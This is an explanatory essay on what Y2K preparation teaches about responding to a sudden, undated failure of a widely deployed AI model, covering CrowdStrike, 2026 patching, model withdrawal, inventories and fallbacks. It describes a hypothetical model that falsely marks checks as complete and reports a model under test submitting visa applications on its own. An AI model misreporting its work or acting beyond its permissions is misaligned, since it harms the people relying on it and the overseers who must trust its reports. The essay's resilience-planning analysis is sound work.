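Y2K remediation would have been difficult to evaluate because companies had no reason to publish their failures, and many could not separate Y2K spending from ordinary upgrades. Researchers could not observe what would have happened without the repairs, but they could have compared similar hospitals, councils or manufacturers that had spent different amounts, and recorded what each one found, what it paid and what went wrong in January 2000. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin wrote that there had been almost no serious peer-reviewed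 research on the costs and benefits of the alternatives.

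## Working out what carries over to an AI failure with no known date

Nobody settled how much Y2K remediation achieved, so people writing about AI have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Some treat it as proof that the world can coordinate against a technical danger, and others as proof that technology scares are inflated.

### Two lessons from the same episode

*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Y2K was a success to repeat. The writer, a specialist in software maintenance, came to this view after watching a talk by Martyn Thomas. The writer gave humanity "a solid F" for its recent coordination against Covid-19 and hoped that work on AI safety would go more like the Y2K repairs.

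The same post lists reasons why Y2K was easier than a pandemic. Specialists did most of the repairs, the fault did not mutate, and the work had an end date. Anyone could change a computer's date to see what would happen without repairs. A reader added that companies had about three years to budget for a one-off job, while governments had about three weeks in March 2020 to choose measures that everyone then had to keep up indefinitely. Nearly all of these advantages came from the nature of the problem rather than from the people who worked on it. Y2K is therefore good evidence that coordination can succeed under favourable conditions, but weak evidence about a harder case.

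Sceptics have compared AI with Y2K for at least as long as the public has debated chatbots. The Palo Alto Daily Post's *Hype about AI is overblown* (2023) compared the excitement over ChatGPT with the "hysteria" over Y2K. Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepts that the date fault was real but argues that fear of it set off a spending frenzy, which companies selling AI are now repeating. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues more broadly that fear of AI is only the latest in a series of mistaken panics. One of its examples is a 1964 prediction of an age of famine.

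Willies has a point about incentives, since even Thomas accepts that suppliers exaggerated the danger to sell their services. But sceptics who cite the quiet rollover tend to overlook the faults that tests found and programmers repaired beforehand. A list of panics that came to nothing is also a poor guide to the next warning, because it leaves out the warnings that proved right.

In *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, the columnist Peggy Noonan dismisses the danger of Y2K but wants people to treat AI "as if this is Y2K, only real". A view of Y2K therefore does not commit anyone to a view of AI, and whether Y2K was overhyped matters less here than whether the methods used to fix it would work on a different kind of fault.

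### Six features that made Y2K manageable

A sudden AI failure is a fault or harmful behaviour in an AI model that appears without warning in many of the services that depend on the model. It would be a common-mode failure, as Y2K threatened to be, but it would probably lack most of the features that helped people prepare for Y2K.

| Feature | Y2K problem | Sudden AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Known years ahead | Unknown |
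| Cause | Two-digit years | Possibly unclear even after the failure |
| Repair | Several proven methods | Possibly none at first |
| Test | Set the clock forward | No single setting is sure to trigger the fault |
| Adaptation | None | Attackers can change their methods |
| Owners' interests | Everyone wanted the fault gone | Some people may profit from it |

Besides motivating people, the fixed date let managers work backwards to plan budgets, hiring and tests. Roger Grimes, who had run a Y2K consulting business, told the trade news site IT Brew that "having a defined date was probably a blessing".

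Midnight also reached different countries at different times, which gave later ones some warning. Stefan Weitz, who worked on Microsoft's internal systems, told IT Brew that staff checked log-ins and email when midnight reached New Zealand and repeated the checks for each time zone. An AI failure might not arrive in stages. Many services use a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, so a bad change to the model could reach customers on every continent at once.

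Programmers also knew what they were looking for. A date calculation might be hard to find in old code, but anyone who found it could see why 00 − 42 gave the wrong age. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, which engineers cannot read as they would a program. If a model starts giving dangerous advice, they may not know why, and then they cannot be sure that a repair has removed the cause.

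The two cases differ most in testing. Weitz's team copied programs into a test environment, ran the clock forward and sent whatever broke to the developers. One such run would reveal a date fault in any part of the program it exercised. A rare fault in an AI model is much harder to catch. If one request in a million triggers it, testers who try 10,000 typical requests have about a 1% chance of seeing it. In a service that handles ten million requests a day, the same fault would occur about ten times daily. Testers can improve their odds by trying the kinds of request most likely to trigger the fault, but they have to guess which those are.

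A bank that repaired its date calculations did not have to worry that the fault would return in another form. Even rivals could safely share repair methods during Y2K, because nobody could use a two-digit year to attack them. With AI, someone may be looking for a way around each repair. A person who wants a model's help with a crime can reword a request that the model has refused, and may not want the weakness fixed.

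Some Y2K work needed none of these six features. Agencies listed their systems, ranked them and wrote contingency plans for their core functions. An organisation can do the same for an AI model without knowing when or how the model will fail, and it can test the plan by switching the model off.

### The lead times

The main American measures came months or years before the rollover.

| Measure | Date | Days before 1 January 2000 | Hours before |
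|---|---|---|---|
| The President creates the Council | 4 February 1998 | 696 | 16,704 |
| The President signs the Disclosure Act | 19 October 1998 | 439 | 10,536 |
| The President creates the ICC | 14 June 1999 | 201 | 4,824 |

Critics complained at the time that the government had acted too late, especially on the ICC. Planners can't count back from a failure with no known date, so the time each measure takes to build is what matters. The Disclosure Act became law quickly, 97 days after Clinton announced the bill, but bank supervisors took 28 months to turn their first advice into enforceable standards.

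Undated failures can spread within hours. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update and withdrew it 78 minutes later, after it had disabled millions of computers. The ICC's 201 days were about 3,700 times as long. Deliberate attacks can be nearly as quick. *Here's a theory for why everything is breaking down* (Lee, 2026) cites an FBI warning about ARTEX, a system hackers use to direct several AI models at a target. Intruders using it had gained privileged access in under three hours. If a president proposed a disclosure law when such an attack started, and Congress passed it as quickly as the 1998 Act, it would become law more than 2,300 hours after the intruders gained access.

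Even telling senior officials about a failure can take longer than CrowdStrike took to release and withdraw its update. On the night of the rollover, with staff on alert everywhere, the deputy defense secretary learned of the satellite ground station's failure three and three-quarter hours after it began, about three times as long.

A coordinator, a disclosure law or a reporting centre could help in the first hours of a sudden AI failure only if it were already in place. A failure that lasts for weeks leaves more time to improvise, as the misdated Medicare claims did in 2000.

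### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside the operating system of customers' computers to watch for signs of attack, so an error in it can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 Greenwich time on 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows computers a small file of instructions for recognising a new kind of attack. The instructions relied on 21 pieces of information, but the software on the computers supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing item, Windows crashed. The file had passed CrowdStrike's automated checks, and the company had not tried it on a small group of customers first.

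Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, fewer than 1% of all Windows computers. Many were at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. Mac and Linux computers did not fail because the file was only for Windows.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. Many crashed again at every restart, before they could download a correction. Staff had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file, and encrypted machines also needed a recovery key. At 15 minutes per computer, repairing all 8.5 million would have taken more than two million hours of work. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike said that about 97% of its Windows software was running again by 25 July.

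The case nearly isolates the value of a known date, because it shared most of Y2K's other advantages. Engineers identified the cause within hours, and the repair was to delete one file. The fault did not adapt, and every owner wanted it gone. A trial on an ordinary Windows computer would very likely have exposed it. But customers had no notice, so they had no extra technicians on duty and could not switch to manual operation beforehand.

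The response to the CrowdStrike outage needed little central direction. CrowdStrike published the repair instructions, and Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers and released a recovery tool. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) passed on the instructions and warned that criminals were posing as technical support. The system owners' staff did most of the repairs, as in January 2000. A national coordinator could have done little to speed up that work once it had begun. An AI failure with an unclear cause would be harder to repair, because there might be no correct instructions to publish on the first day.

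### The 2026 rush to patch flaws found by AI

In 2026 AI models began finding security flaws in ordinary software faster than people could repair them. The episode shows how governments and companies coordinate when many organisations share a fault with no known failure date, although the AI models themselves were not failing.

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) dates the surge in disclosed software flaws from April, when Anthropic introduced its AI model Claude Mythos Preview. By 13 November, more than 100,000 flaws had been disclosed that year, about 315 a day and more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 in a single monthly release in July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, saw signs in November that the surge had peaked, but the head of the security firm Sophos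 told Lee that 2027 would bring even more flaws.

The US government set up a clearing house called Gold Eagle in July. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), it collects reports of flaws, ranks them and coordinates repairs across essential industries. Like the Council, it mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix anything. The Council began with a clear lead, but the administration did not specify which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Such ranking is more valuable now than it was for Y2K, when organisations had one main fault to look for.

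The hardest test came in October with two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a site's computers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month response that OpenAI led. The security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find one flaw, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes while Wiz, the internet company Cloudflare and others prepared protections for websites.

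These organisations had good reason to work in secret, whereas the Y2K bodies had tried to publish as much as they could. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, explains that AI models can quickly turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack, so the group planned to announce the flaws only when the patches were ready, in effect trying to set its own rollover date. The plan broke down near the end, and the PHP Foundation rushed to publish information earlier than intended. Scribner (2026), in *Black October*, reported that governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 21 October.

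The group therefore had about two months to prepare, roughly a third of the ICC's lead time, while most website owners had hours or days at most. The owners' short notice was probably unavoidable, because warning all of them in August, as a Y2K working group would have done, would also have warned attackers.

One of the PHP flaws also shows how the response to a warning can stall without a deadline. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reported that the flaw's history went back to a 2024 security audit. Some possible repairs would have broken older programs, and others would have required outside developers to change many add-ons. PHP's small security team worked by consensus, knew of no way to use the flaw to run code, and feared choosing the wrong repair. Work stalled and restarted for months. Many agencies also delayed their Y2K work, but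 they could not delay it past 1999.

### The November 2026 outages

In November, several large organisations suffered outages within a week, and many people suspected a common cause. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported what each organisation or official had said.

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause | Stated link to flaws found by AI |
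|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer, and a failure during a server upgrade | None; Microsoft said AI was not the cause but did not explain what the fix was for |
| 13 November | FAA | A fault in its network | None |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected hardware systems | None |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update | None |
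| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance on a classified network | Yes, to the patching after the PHP alert |

The fault at the FAA stopped flights across the country for more than four hours. Early findings pointed to a contractor updating old equipment at a remote site (Berger and Rose, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*, 2026). Sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and then a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026).

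The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) repeated that position on 18 November. Attackers breached an unclassified CIA system in a separate incident that became public later that month.

The only official link to AI comes from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who said that some NSA systems did not restart properly after staff patched them in response to the PHP alert. At Microsoft, Apple and the FAA, the stated causes also involved updates or upgrades. That fits the theory that hurried patching is breaking things, but updates cause outages in ordinary years too, and none of the three has said it was repairing a flaw found by AI. The theory is well supported for the NSA and plausible but unproven for the others. Y2K offers a precedent,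 since the repair caused the most serious American failure of the rollover.

Officials had to explain the outages while still investigating them. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the secretaries of transportation and homeland security had given varying explanations for the halt to flights. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had said on television that AI might be responsible, citing conversations with technology executives. On 18 November he told Congress he was 98% confident that foreign adversaries were not responsible. The FBI said its cyber teams had taken part in the investigations from the first day and had found no malicious activity.

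The ICC handled this part of the job better, because officials on loan from the agencies could quickly check a rumour. That method doesn't depend on a known date, although it needs a place and staff. It would be especially useful in an AI failure, when the public may blame AI for any fault that happens the same week.

The government's next steps were quick but loosely defined. Mullin planned a call to ask companies to warn customers before large upgrades, and said "we're not pressuring the industry to do it." The White House named a new national cyber director on 19 November, according to AP's *White House* (2026). A week later, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated effort to modernise federal systems. Starks (2026) reported in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight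 need for resilient systems* that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, thought the attention to flaws found by AI might have overshadowed the need to withstand failures of every kind.

Mullin's request resembles Koskinen's method of asking companies to share information, but advance notice is harder to give for security patches. Lee wants federal agencies to coordinate updates where they can, as a city plans road closures. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that a patch has to be installed as soon as it exists because attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and that this will cause instability. Both can be right about different updates. An upgrade that doesn't fix a flaw under attack can follow a schedule and start with a small group, as CrowdStrike's update should have. A patch for a flaw under attack may have to go out before it is fully tested, so the organisation installing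 it needs a way to keep working if the patch fails.

### Where the fault sits

Y2K repairs had to happen in many separate systems, and even when a supplier wrote the patch, each owner had to install it. A hosted AI model may have customers in just as many industries, but its provider controls every copy and can change or withdraw the model for every customer.

| Faulty software | Who holds it | Who can repair it | Can one organisation withdraw it? |
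|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K business software | Each owner | Each owner, sometimes with a supplier's patch | No |
| CrowdStrike's update | Each customer's computer | The customer's staff, once the computer had crashed | Only from computers that had not received it |
| Hosted AI model | The provider | The provider | Yes |
| Downloaded AI model | Everyone with a copy | Each person with a copy | No |

The provider of a hosted model can fix it centrally, so nobody has to persuade thousands of organisations to finish the same job, which was probably the most laborious part of Y2K. Central control also concentrates the risk, because one bad change can reach everyone and customers cannot repair the model themselves. They depend on the provider to notice the fault, admit it and act, as small banks depended on the companies that processed their data. Bank supervisors dealt with that dependence by examining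 the processors directly.

A provider can often return to an earlier version of the model, which is usually the quickest repair if that version does not have the same fault. Otherwise the provider may have to withdraw the model.

### What withdrawal does to users

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The department had to deal with only one company and already had a legal power it could use. Koskinen had no comparable power over companies, and no single company could have removed the date fault.

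For 19 days, customers of those two models had to use something else or stop the work. The difficulty of switching depends on the use. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with letters can switch in minutes. A company that uses a model to sort insurance claims has to test the replacement first, because another model may interpret its instructions differently or make different mistakes. If many customers switch at once, the remaining providers may not have enough computing capacity. Supervisors checked for this kind of capacity in preparing for Y2K, when they looked at whether sound data processors had room for the customers of any that failed.

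Withdrawal can therefore itself become a common-mode failure. The June case was fairly mild because it covered only the two most advanced models. A fault shared by all of a provider's models would leave its customers with fewer alternatives.

To see why the alternatives matter, suppose each useful answer from a model is worth $1 to customers and each harmful answer costs $500.

| What customers can use instead | Value lost per answer if the provider withdraws the model | Withdrawal pays if harmful answers exceed |
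|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.00 | about 0.2% |
| A sound model worth 80 cents per answer | $0.20 | about 0.04% |

If customers have a usable replacement, withdrawing a faulty model makes sense at a fifth of the failure rate that would justify it otherwise. Preparing an alternative therefore makes it easier for a provider or a government to act early. Customers without one put pressure on the provider to keep the model running.

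Withdrawing a model also leaves its earlier work in place. If a model has been writing faulty code or misjudging claims for a month, the results are already in its customers' systems. Each customer has to find and correct the errors, and the provider may not know where they are. That part of the repair would be as scattered as Y2K remediation, and the errors would be harder to search for than two-digit years unless customers had recorded which work the model did.

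### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Lee describes such models as "unable to be reined in". Anyone with suitable computers can download the file and run the model without contacting the developer again. The developer can remove the file from its website, but people who already have copies can still use, share or alter them. A government could ban the model's use, but to enforce the ban it would have to find the users.

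If a downloaded model had a dangerous fault, the developer could publish a corrected version and ask everyone to install it. Honest users would then face much the same job as in Y2K. They would have to find which of their products contained the model, including products from suppliers who had not mentioned it, then replace the model and test each product. The Council's sector working groups would suit that task well, because trade associations could pass on the warning and the test results.

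Those methods would not work on someone who wants to keep the fault. A criminal who uses a downloaded model to break into computers can keep the old version, so defenders have to repair the systems under attack instead of the model.

A downloaded model keeps working if a provider releases a bad update or is suddenly ordered to withdraw a hosted model, so a hospital might keep one as a backup. The backup would not help if it shared the hosted model's fault, which could happen if the same developer trained both or if one was trained on the other's answers.

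## Preparing in advance for a sudden AI failure

A hospital that keeps a second AI model as a backup also needs to know which services use the first model, whom to call when it malfunctions, and how to carry on if neither model is safe. Y2K planners dealt with similar problems, and many of their measures did not depend on a date. Those measures would need changes for AI, mostly because a failure could happen at any time and might not look like a failure at first.

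### Listing which services depend on which models

The inventories that federal agencies made for Y2K stayed useful afterwards. GAO reported that in several later projects, the housing department reused its records of how its systems connected to one another and to outside partners.

A Y2K inventory stayed accurate for a while because old code changed slowly, but an AI inventory goes out of date whenever a provider releases a new version, a supplier switches models, or staff adopt a tool without telling anyone. Organisations would have to update it each time they bought or changed a product. Each entry would need to list the model and version, the supplier, what the model can do without a person's approval, and where to find a record of its work.

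One organisation's list does not show how many others share its model. Suppose 70 of a country's 100 banks buy fraud-checking software from five vendors, each supplying 14 banks. If all five vendors use the same model, one fault could affect all 70 banks, but a supervisor who counts vendors will conclude that no single failure could affect more than 14. The supervisor can discover the shared model only if the vendors say which model they use and someone combines the answers. The nearest Y2K precedent for such a combined list is Action 2000's map of how Britain's essential services depended on one another. The list would also help an attacker choose a target, so whoever kept it would have to restrict access.

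### Protecting companies that report faults

Koskinen recalled in Government Executive that he had told Congress that if it could do only one thing about Y2K, it should limit companies' liability for sharing information. The House passed the bill, the Disclosure Act, without objection. According to GAO, the Council later said the act had made more sharing possible. For example, several large telephone companies offered to help smaller ones that contacted them.

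A similar law for AI faults could not expire after three years. It would have to protect confidential reports as well as public statements, because a description of a fault may show an attacker how to trigger it. It would also have to define the faults it covered, which was easy for the two-digit year problem. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that laws and company policies already mention "loss of control" of AI but have no shared, usable definition of it. Like the Disclosure Act, the law should protect the report and leave the company liable for the harm, so that a developer could not escape responsibility for a dangerous product by reporting it.

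### Contacts who can act at any hour

Koskinen asked agencies for representatives who could make decisions on the spot. He also had to persuade trade associations to do practical work, since many told him they lobbied and wrote policy papers but "never organize operations".

For AI, each sector would need a rota of contacts instead of one named person, because a failure could begin at 3 a.m. on a holiday and people change jobs. A hospital's contact would need authority to disconnect a model before anyone had proved it was at fault, and the provider's contact would need authority to return customers to an earlier version of the model. Monthly test calls would show whether the phone numbers still worked.

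### Reporting by exception

During the rollover, the ICC presumed that a sector was working normally unless someone reported otherwise. This kept the number of reports manageable, and it was reasonable because so many people were watching their systems at midnight. A sudden AI failure could happen on an ordinary day, when a lack of reports may only mean that nobody has checked. The ICC's colour ratings also measured lost service, so a model that kept running but approved bad loans would still have been rated green.

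Organisations would have to report unexplained AI behaviour as well as lost service. Every report should give the model and version, so that a central office could match reports from different sectors. Matching would also reduce false alarms. Suppose 1,000 organisations each send a mistaken report about once in 1,000 days, and the mistakes fall evenly across 20 models. The office would receive about one mistaken report a day, but seldom two about the same model on the same day.

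| Reports about one model in a day needed for an alert | Average time between false alerts |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 day |
| 2 | about 6 weeks |
| 3 | about 7 years |

These figures assume that the mistakes are independent. A news story about one model could make people everywhere suspect it at once, so staff would still have to check a cluster of reports. Waiting for a third report would also delay the response to a real failure.

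### Working without the model

According to GAO, the State Department wrote its Y2K contingency plans around the work its computers supported, so the plans applied to any failure of those computers. Similar plans would also cover a faulty AI model if staff could still do the work without it.

Returning to manual work may be harder than it was in 2000, when many people remembered the manual method. Suppose an insurer's model handles 10,000 claims a day, and its 50 remaining claims staff can handle 2,000 between them, or 40 each. After five days without the model, 40,000 claims are waiting. If the restored model can process 12,000 a day, it clears only 2,000 old claims a day on top of the new ones and needs 20 days to catch up. The plan must therefore specify which fifth of the claims to handle first during an outage. An insurer can find its own figures by switching the model off for a few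 hours on a normal working day.

### What exercises have found

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members during a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had funded. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable model for anyone to download, so the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer helped.

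In the exercises, officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They couldn't decide what to protect first because they had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks. The exercises used one scenario and about 50 people, so they are weak evidence of how well governments would perform, though better evidence of what information officials would lack. Inventories and agreed thresholds would supply some of that information.

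Y2K exercises took place shortly before a known event. A sudden AI failure would come without warning, so exercises for it would have to continue indefinitely, and some should be unannounced.

### One failure, from the first hour to the first week

Suppose a provider updates a widely used hosted model. Banks use the model to review suspicious payments, hospitals to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, and electricity companies to sort equipment alarms. The new version sometimes marks a check as complete without doing it, but no service stops and every screen looks normal.

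In the first hour, perhaps one person notices. A hospital pharmacist sees a dangerous drug combination that the model has approved and tells the hospital's IT staff, who call the software vendor. The model's provider could return every customer to the earlier version, but it has not yet heard of the problem. During the Y2K rollover, technicians were already on duty and knew what fault to look for, and nothing replaces that advantage in a sudden AI failure. A tested fallback helps most at this stage, because the hospital can switch the model off and check prescriptions by hand without waiting for proof. With an inventory, the IT staff can also look up which model is inside the software and alert its provider and their sector's contact directly.

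By the evening, a bank finds that it has released payments that should have waited for review, and tells its supervisor. An engineer at an electricity company finds a serious alarm among those the model has closed, and tells the industry's association. If the three sectors do not compare reports, they will investigate the failure as three separate faults. If every report names the model and version, a central office can match them that night and call the provider's contact, who can withdraw the update. Without legal protection, the provider's lawyers may advise it to admit nothing. If the provider refuses to act, the government must find a legal power that applies, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June 2026.

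Some customers will act before they receive instructions. In 2017 the WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them early enough, according to Chatham House, a London policy institute. One hospital can do that safely if it has a good fallback, but if every hospital in a region shuts down its systems at once, they may all need the same extra pharmacists.

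Over the following week, the earlier version prevents new errors, but Tuesday's errors remain. Banks have to trace payments, hospitals have to contact patients, and electricity companies have to inspect the equipment behind each closed alarm. Sector working groups would help, since one bank's method for finding skipped checks would probably work for other banks. Help across borders would be harder to arrange. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that no international body has the job of coordinating responses to AI incidents, so nobody would fill the role the IY2KCC had.

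Then a researcher finds the same fault in a downloaded model that a developer trained on the hosted model's answers. Nobody can withdraw this model. Officials can tell its users how to detect the fault and ask them to stop using the model, but criminals can also learn from a public warning which payment checks may be missing.

### The case for planning the response

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2026 conference paper by Isaak Mengesha, argues that AI companies have prepared very little for a failure that spreads across sectors. Their safety policies describe tests before release and the capability levels at which a company will add safeguards or hold a model back. These policies mostly depend on prevention working. A hospital or regulator could not learn from them how the company would respond to such a failure, so everyone might have to discuss the response for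 the first time during the crisis.

Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. Contributions collapsed when players did not know how much was enough, even among people who wanted to cooperate. Y2K planners did not know exactly how much work was enough either, but they knew the deadline. The timing of a sudden AI failure is unknown, and if that uncertainty has a similar effect, companies will be slower to cooperate over AI than they were over Y2K.

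Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. The authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority would then look for gaps. In the Tuesday case, it might find that the provider expected hospitals to switch the model off, while the hospitals planned to wait for the provider.

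Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, are more concerned with governments. They think international agreement on AI has stalled and that a crisis could briefly make it possible. Chatham House recommends that governments and companies prepare for that moment by:

- drafting agreements in advance, as American officials did with limits on some refrigerant gases years before countries adopted them in 2016
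- setting up emergency lines between governments, and between governments and AI companies
- defining emergency powers, the conditions that activate them and the courts' power to limit them
- building shutdown switches into AI systems
- forming rapid-response teams from the existing network of government AI safety institutes

The paper bases much of this on three cases: the 2008 financial crisis, WannaCry and Covid-19. It concludes that crises mostly strengthen institutions that already exist, though three selected cases cannot prove that. The Council was new and worked well, but it seems a weak counterexample because it had almost two years to prepare and relied on existing agencies and trade associations.

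A shutdown switch is useful in fewer situations than the other proposals, because it cannot stop downloaded copies and no one can use it safely until customers have a fallback.

### Cost, false alarms and weak incentives

Governments paid for the ICC once, but because an AI failure has no known date, they would have to pay for a standing centre every year. Suppose the centre costs $50 million a year, about what the ICC cost in total, and would reduce the damage from a major $10 billion AI failure by 30%, saving $3 billion. It would pay for itself if such failures happened more than once every 60 years, but nobody knows whether they will. Mengesha suggests starting with something much cheaper: a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review their plans, and regular exercises.

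Mengesha accepts that false alarms would damage trust and create pressure to loosen the thresholds. A graded response would limit the problem. After the first alert, customers could be asked to check a sample of the model's work by hand, and only a confirmed fault would lead to a shutdown. A mistaken alert would then waste a few hours' work.

Weak incentives are harder to overcome. A company that prepares well pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to others. Companies also like to stay free to decide later, and a published trigger commits them to act. Mengesha proposes giving companies with good plans preference for government contracts, and making companies post a bond that they lose if they fail to act as promised. Chatham House wants AI companies to agree on their roles in a crisis, but calls the current competitive climate "highly unfavourable" for such agreements.

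Koskinen could embarrass laggards partly because the rollover would soon expose them. A sudden AI failure has no known date, so a company with a poor plan may look as ready as its rivals for years. Mengesha concedes that some organisations might file plans they could not carry out or did not intend to. A scheduled exercise with published results would partly make up for the lack of a deadline, because a company would know the day on which others would see its plan fail.

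### How long Y2K readiness lasted

The IY2KCC and the Council closed within months of the rollover. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem warned that breaking up successful programmes so fast and scattering their experts carried some risk. It thought an international body like the IY2KCC could be useful for future computer problems.

In September 2000, GAO wrote that the government had not sustained the focused leadership of the Y2K effort. It suggested that Congress create a chief information officer for the whole government. OMB replied that Y2K had been a simpler problem because it was finite and had a fixed deadline, whereas threats to computer security kept changing. The approach that worked for Y2K therefore might not suit those threats.

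Individual agencies kept some of what they had gained. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, said it was better prepared for several emergencies at once. But GAO also reported that recent audits had found significant security weaknesses at 24 of the largest agencies, including missing or weak plans for keeping services running, though it did not say how many agencies had this problem. All 24 had been preparing contingency plans for Y2K less than a year earlier, so some plans had either covered too little or already lapsed.

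The sector information-sharing centres outlasted the Council, but they belonged to a separate programme, which President Clinton had started in May 1998 to protect essential services from attack. By mid-June 2000, finance and telecommunications had centres, and officials expected several more that year. The official in charge said the programme was taking the same partnership approach as the Y2K effort. Congress was also considering a bill, modelled partly on the Disclosure Act, to encourage companies to share information about cyberattacks.

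The most likely reason for the difference is that the date fault had been dealt with, while cyberattacks continued. A few organisations provide only weak evidence, and a centre can survive without being ready for a crisis. Even so, it seems better to make sector centres and regulators responsible for AI failures than a new council that might wait years for its first emergency. The existing bodies handle other incidents every week, so they find out when a contact's number has changed.

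### What governments and companies had promised by December 2026

Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no dates until December, when they agreed to these, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

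- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline without anyone having checked a model.

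The White House's AI task force has told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force's first action came after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, an incident that a State Department spokesman had described.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a Manchester Compact on 30 November in a Prime Minister's Office statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Britain plans to seek agreement on it while chairing the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

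| Measure | White House accord and task force | Proposed Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of services that use each model | Not announced | Not announced |
| Legal protection for sharing faults | Not announced | Not announced |
| Named contacts | Partly, if the companies' safety teams take on the role | Not announced |
| Incident reports | Yes, from developers | Yes, if countries agree |
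| Tested manual fallback | Not announced | Not announced |
| Exercises | Not announced | Not announced |

Both efforts concentrate on preventing and disclosing failures, which fits Mengesha's criticism. The accord places no duties on the banks, hospitals and utilities that would have to work without a model. CGTN (2026) reported that another American measure, an executive order, directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a voluntary clearing house with infrastructure operators. The clearing house is meant to find and fix software flaws, so it would need a wider remit to collect reports of harmful behaviour by a model.

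China has planned its response more explicitly. The Strategist, an Australian policy publication, reported that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks. Chinese guidelines also define severity levels and a four-phase response, which would address the problem that delayed officials in the European exercises. However, local officials may not have practised the plan.

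The American companies could fill one gap without a new agreement. They are about to hire auditors, and could ask the auditors to test whether each company can reach all its customers at night, tell those customers which version of its AI they are using, and return them to an earlier one.
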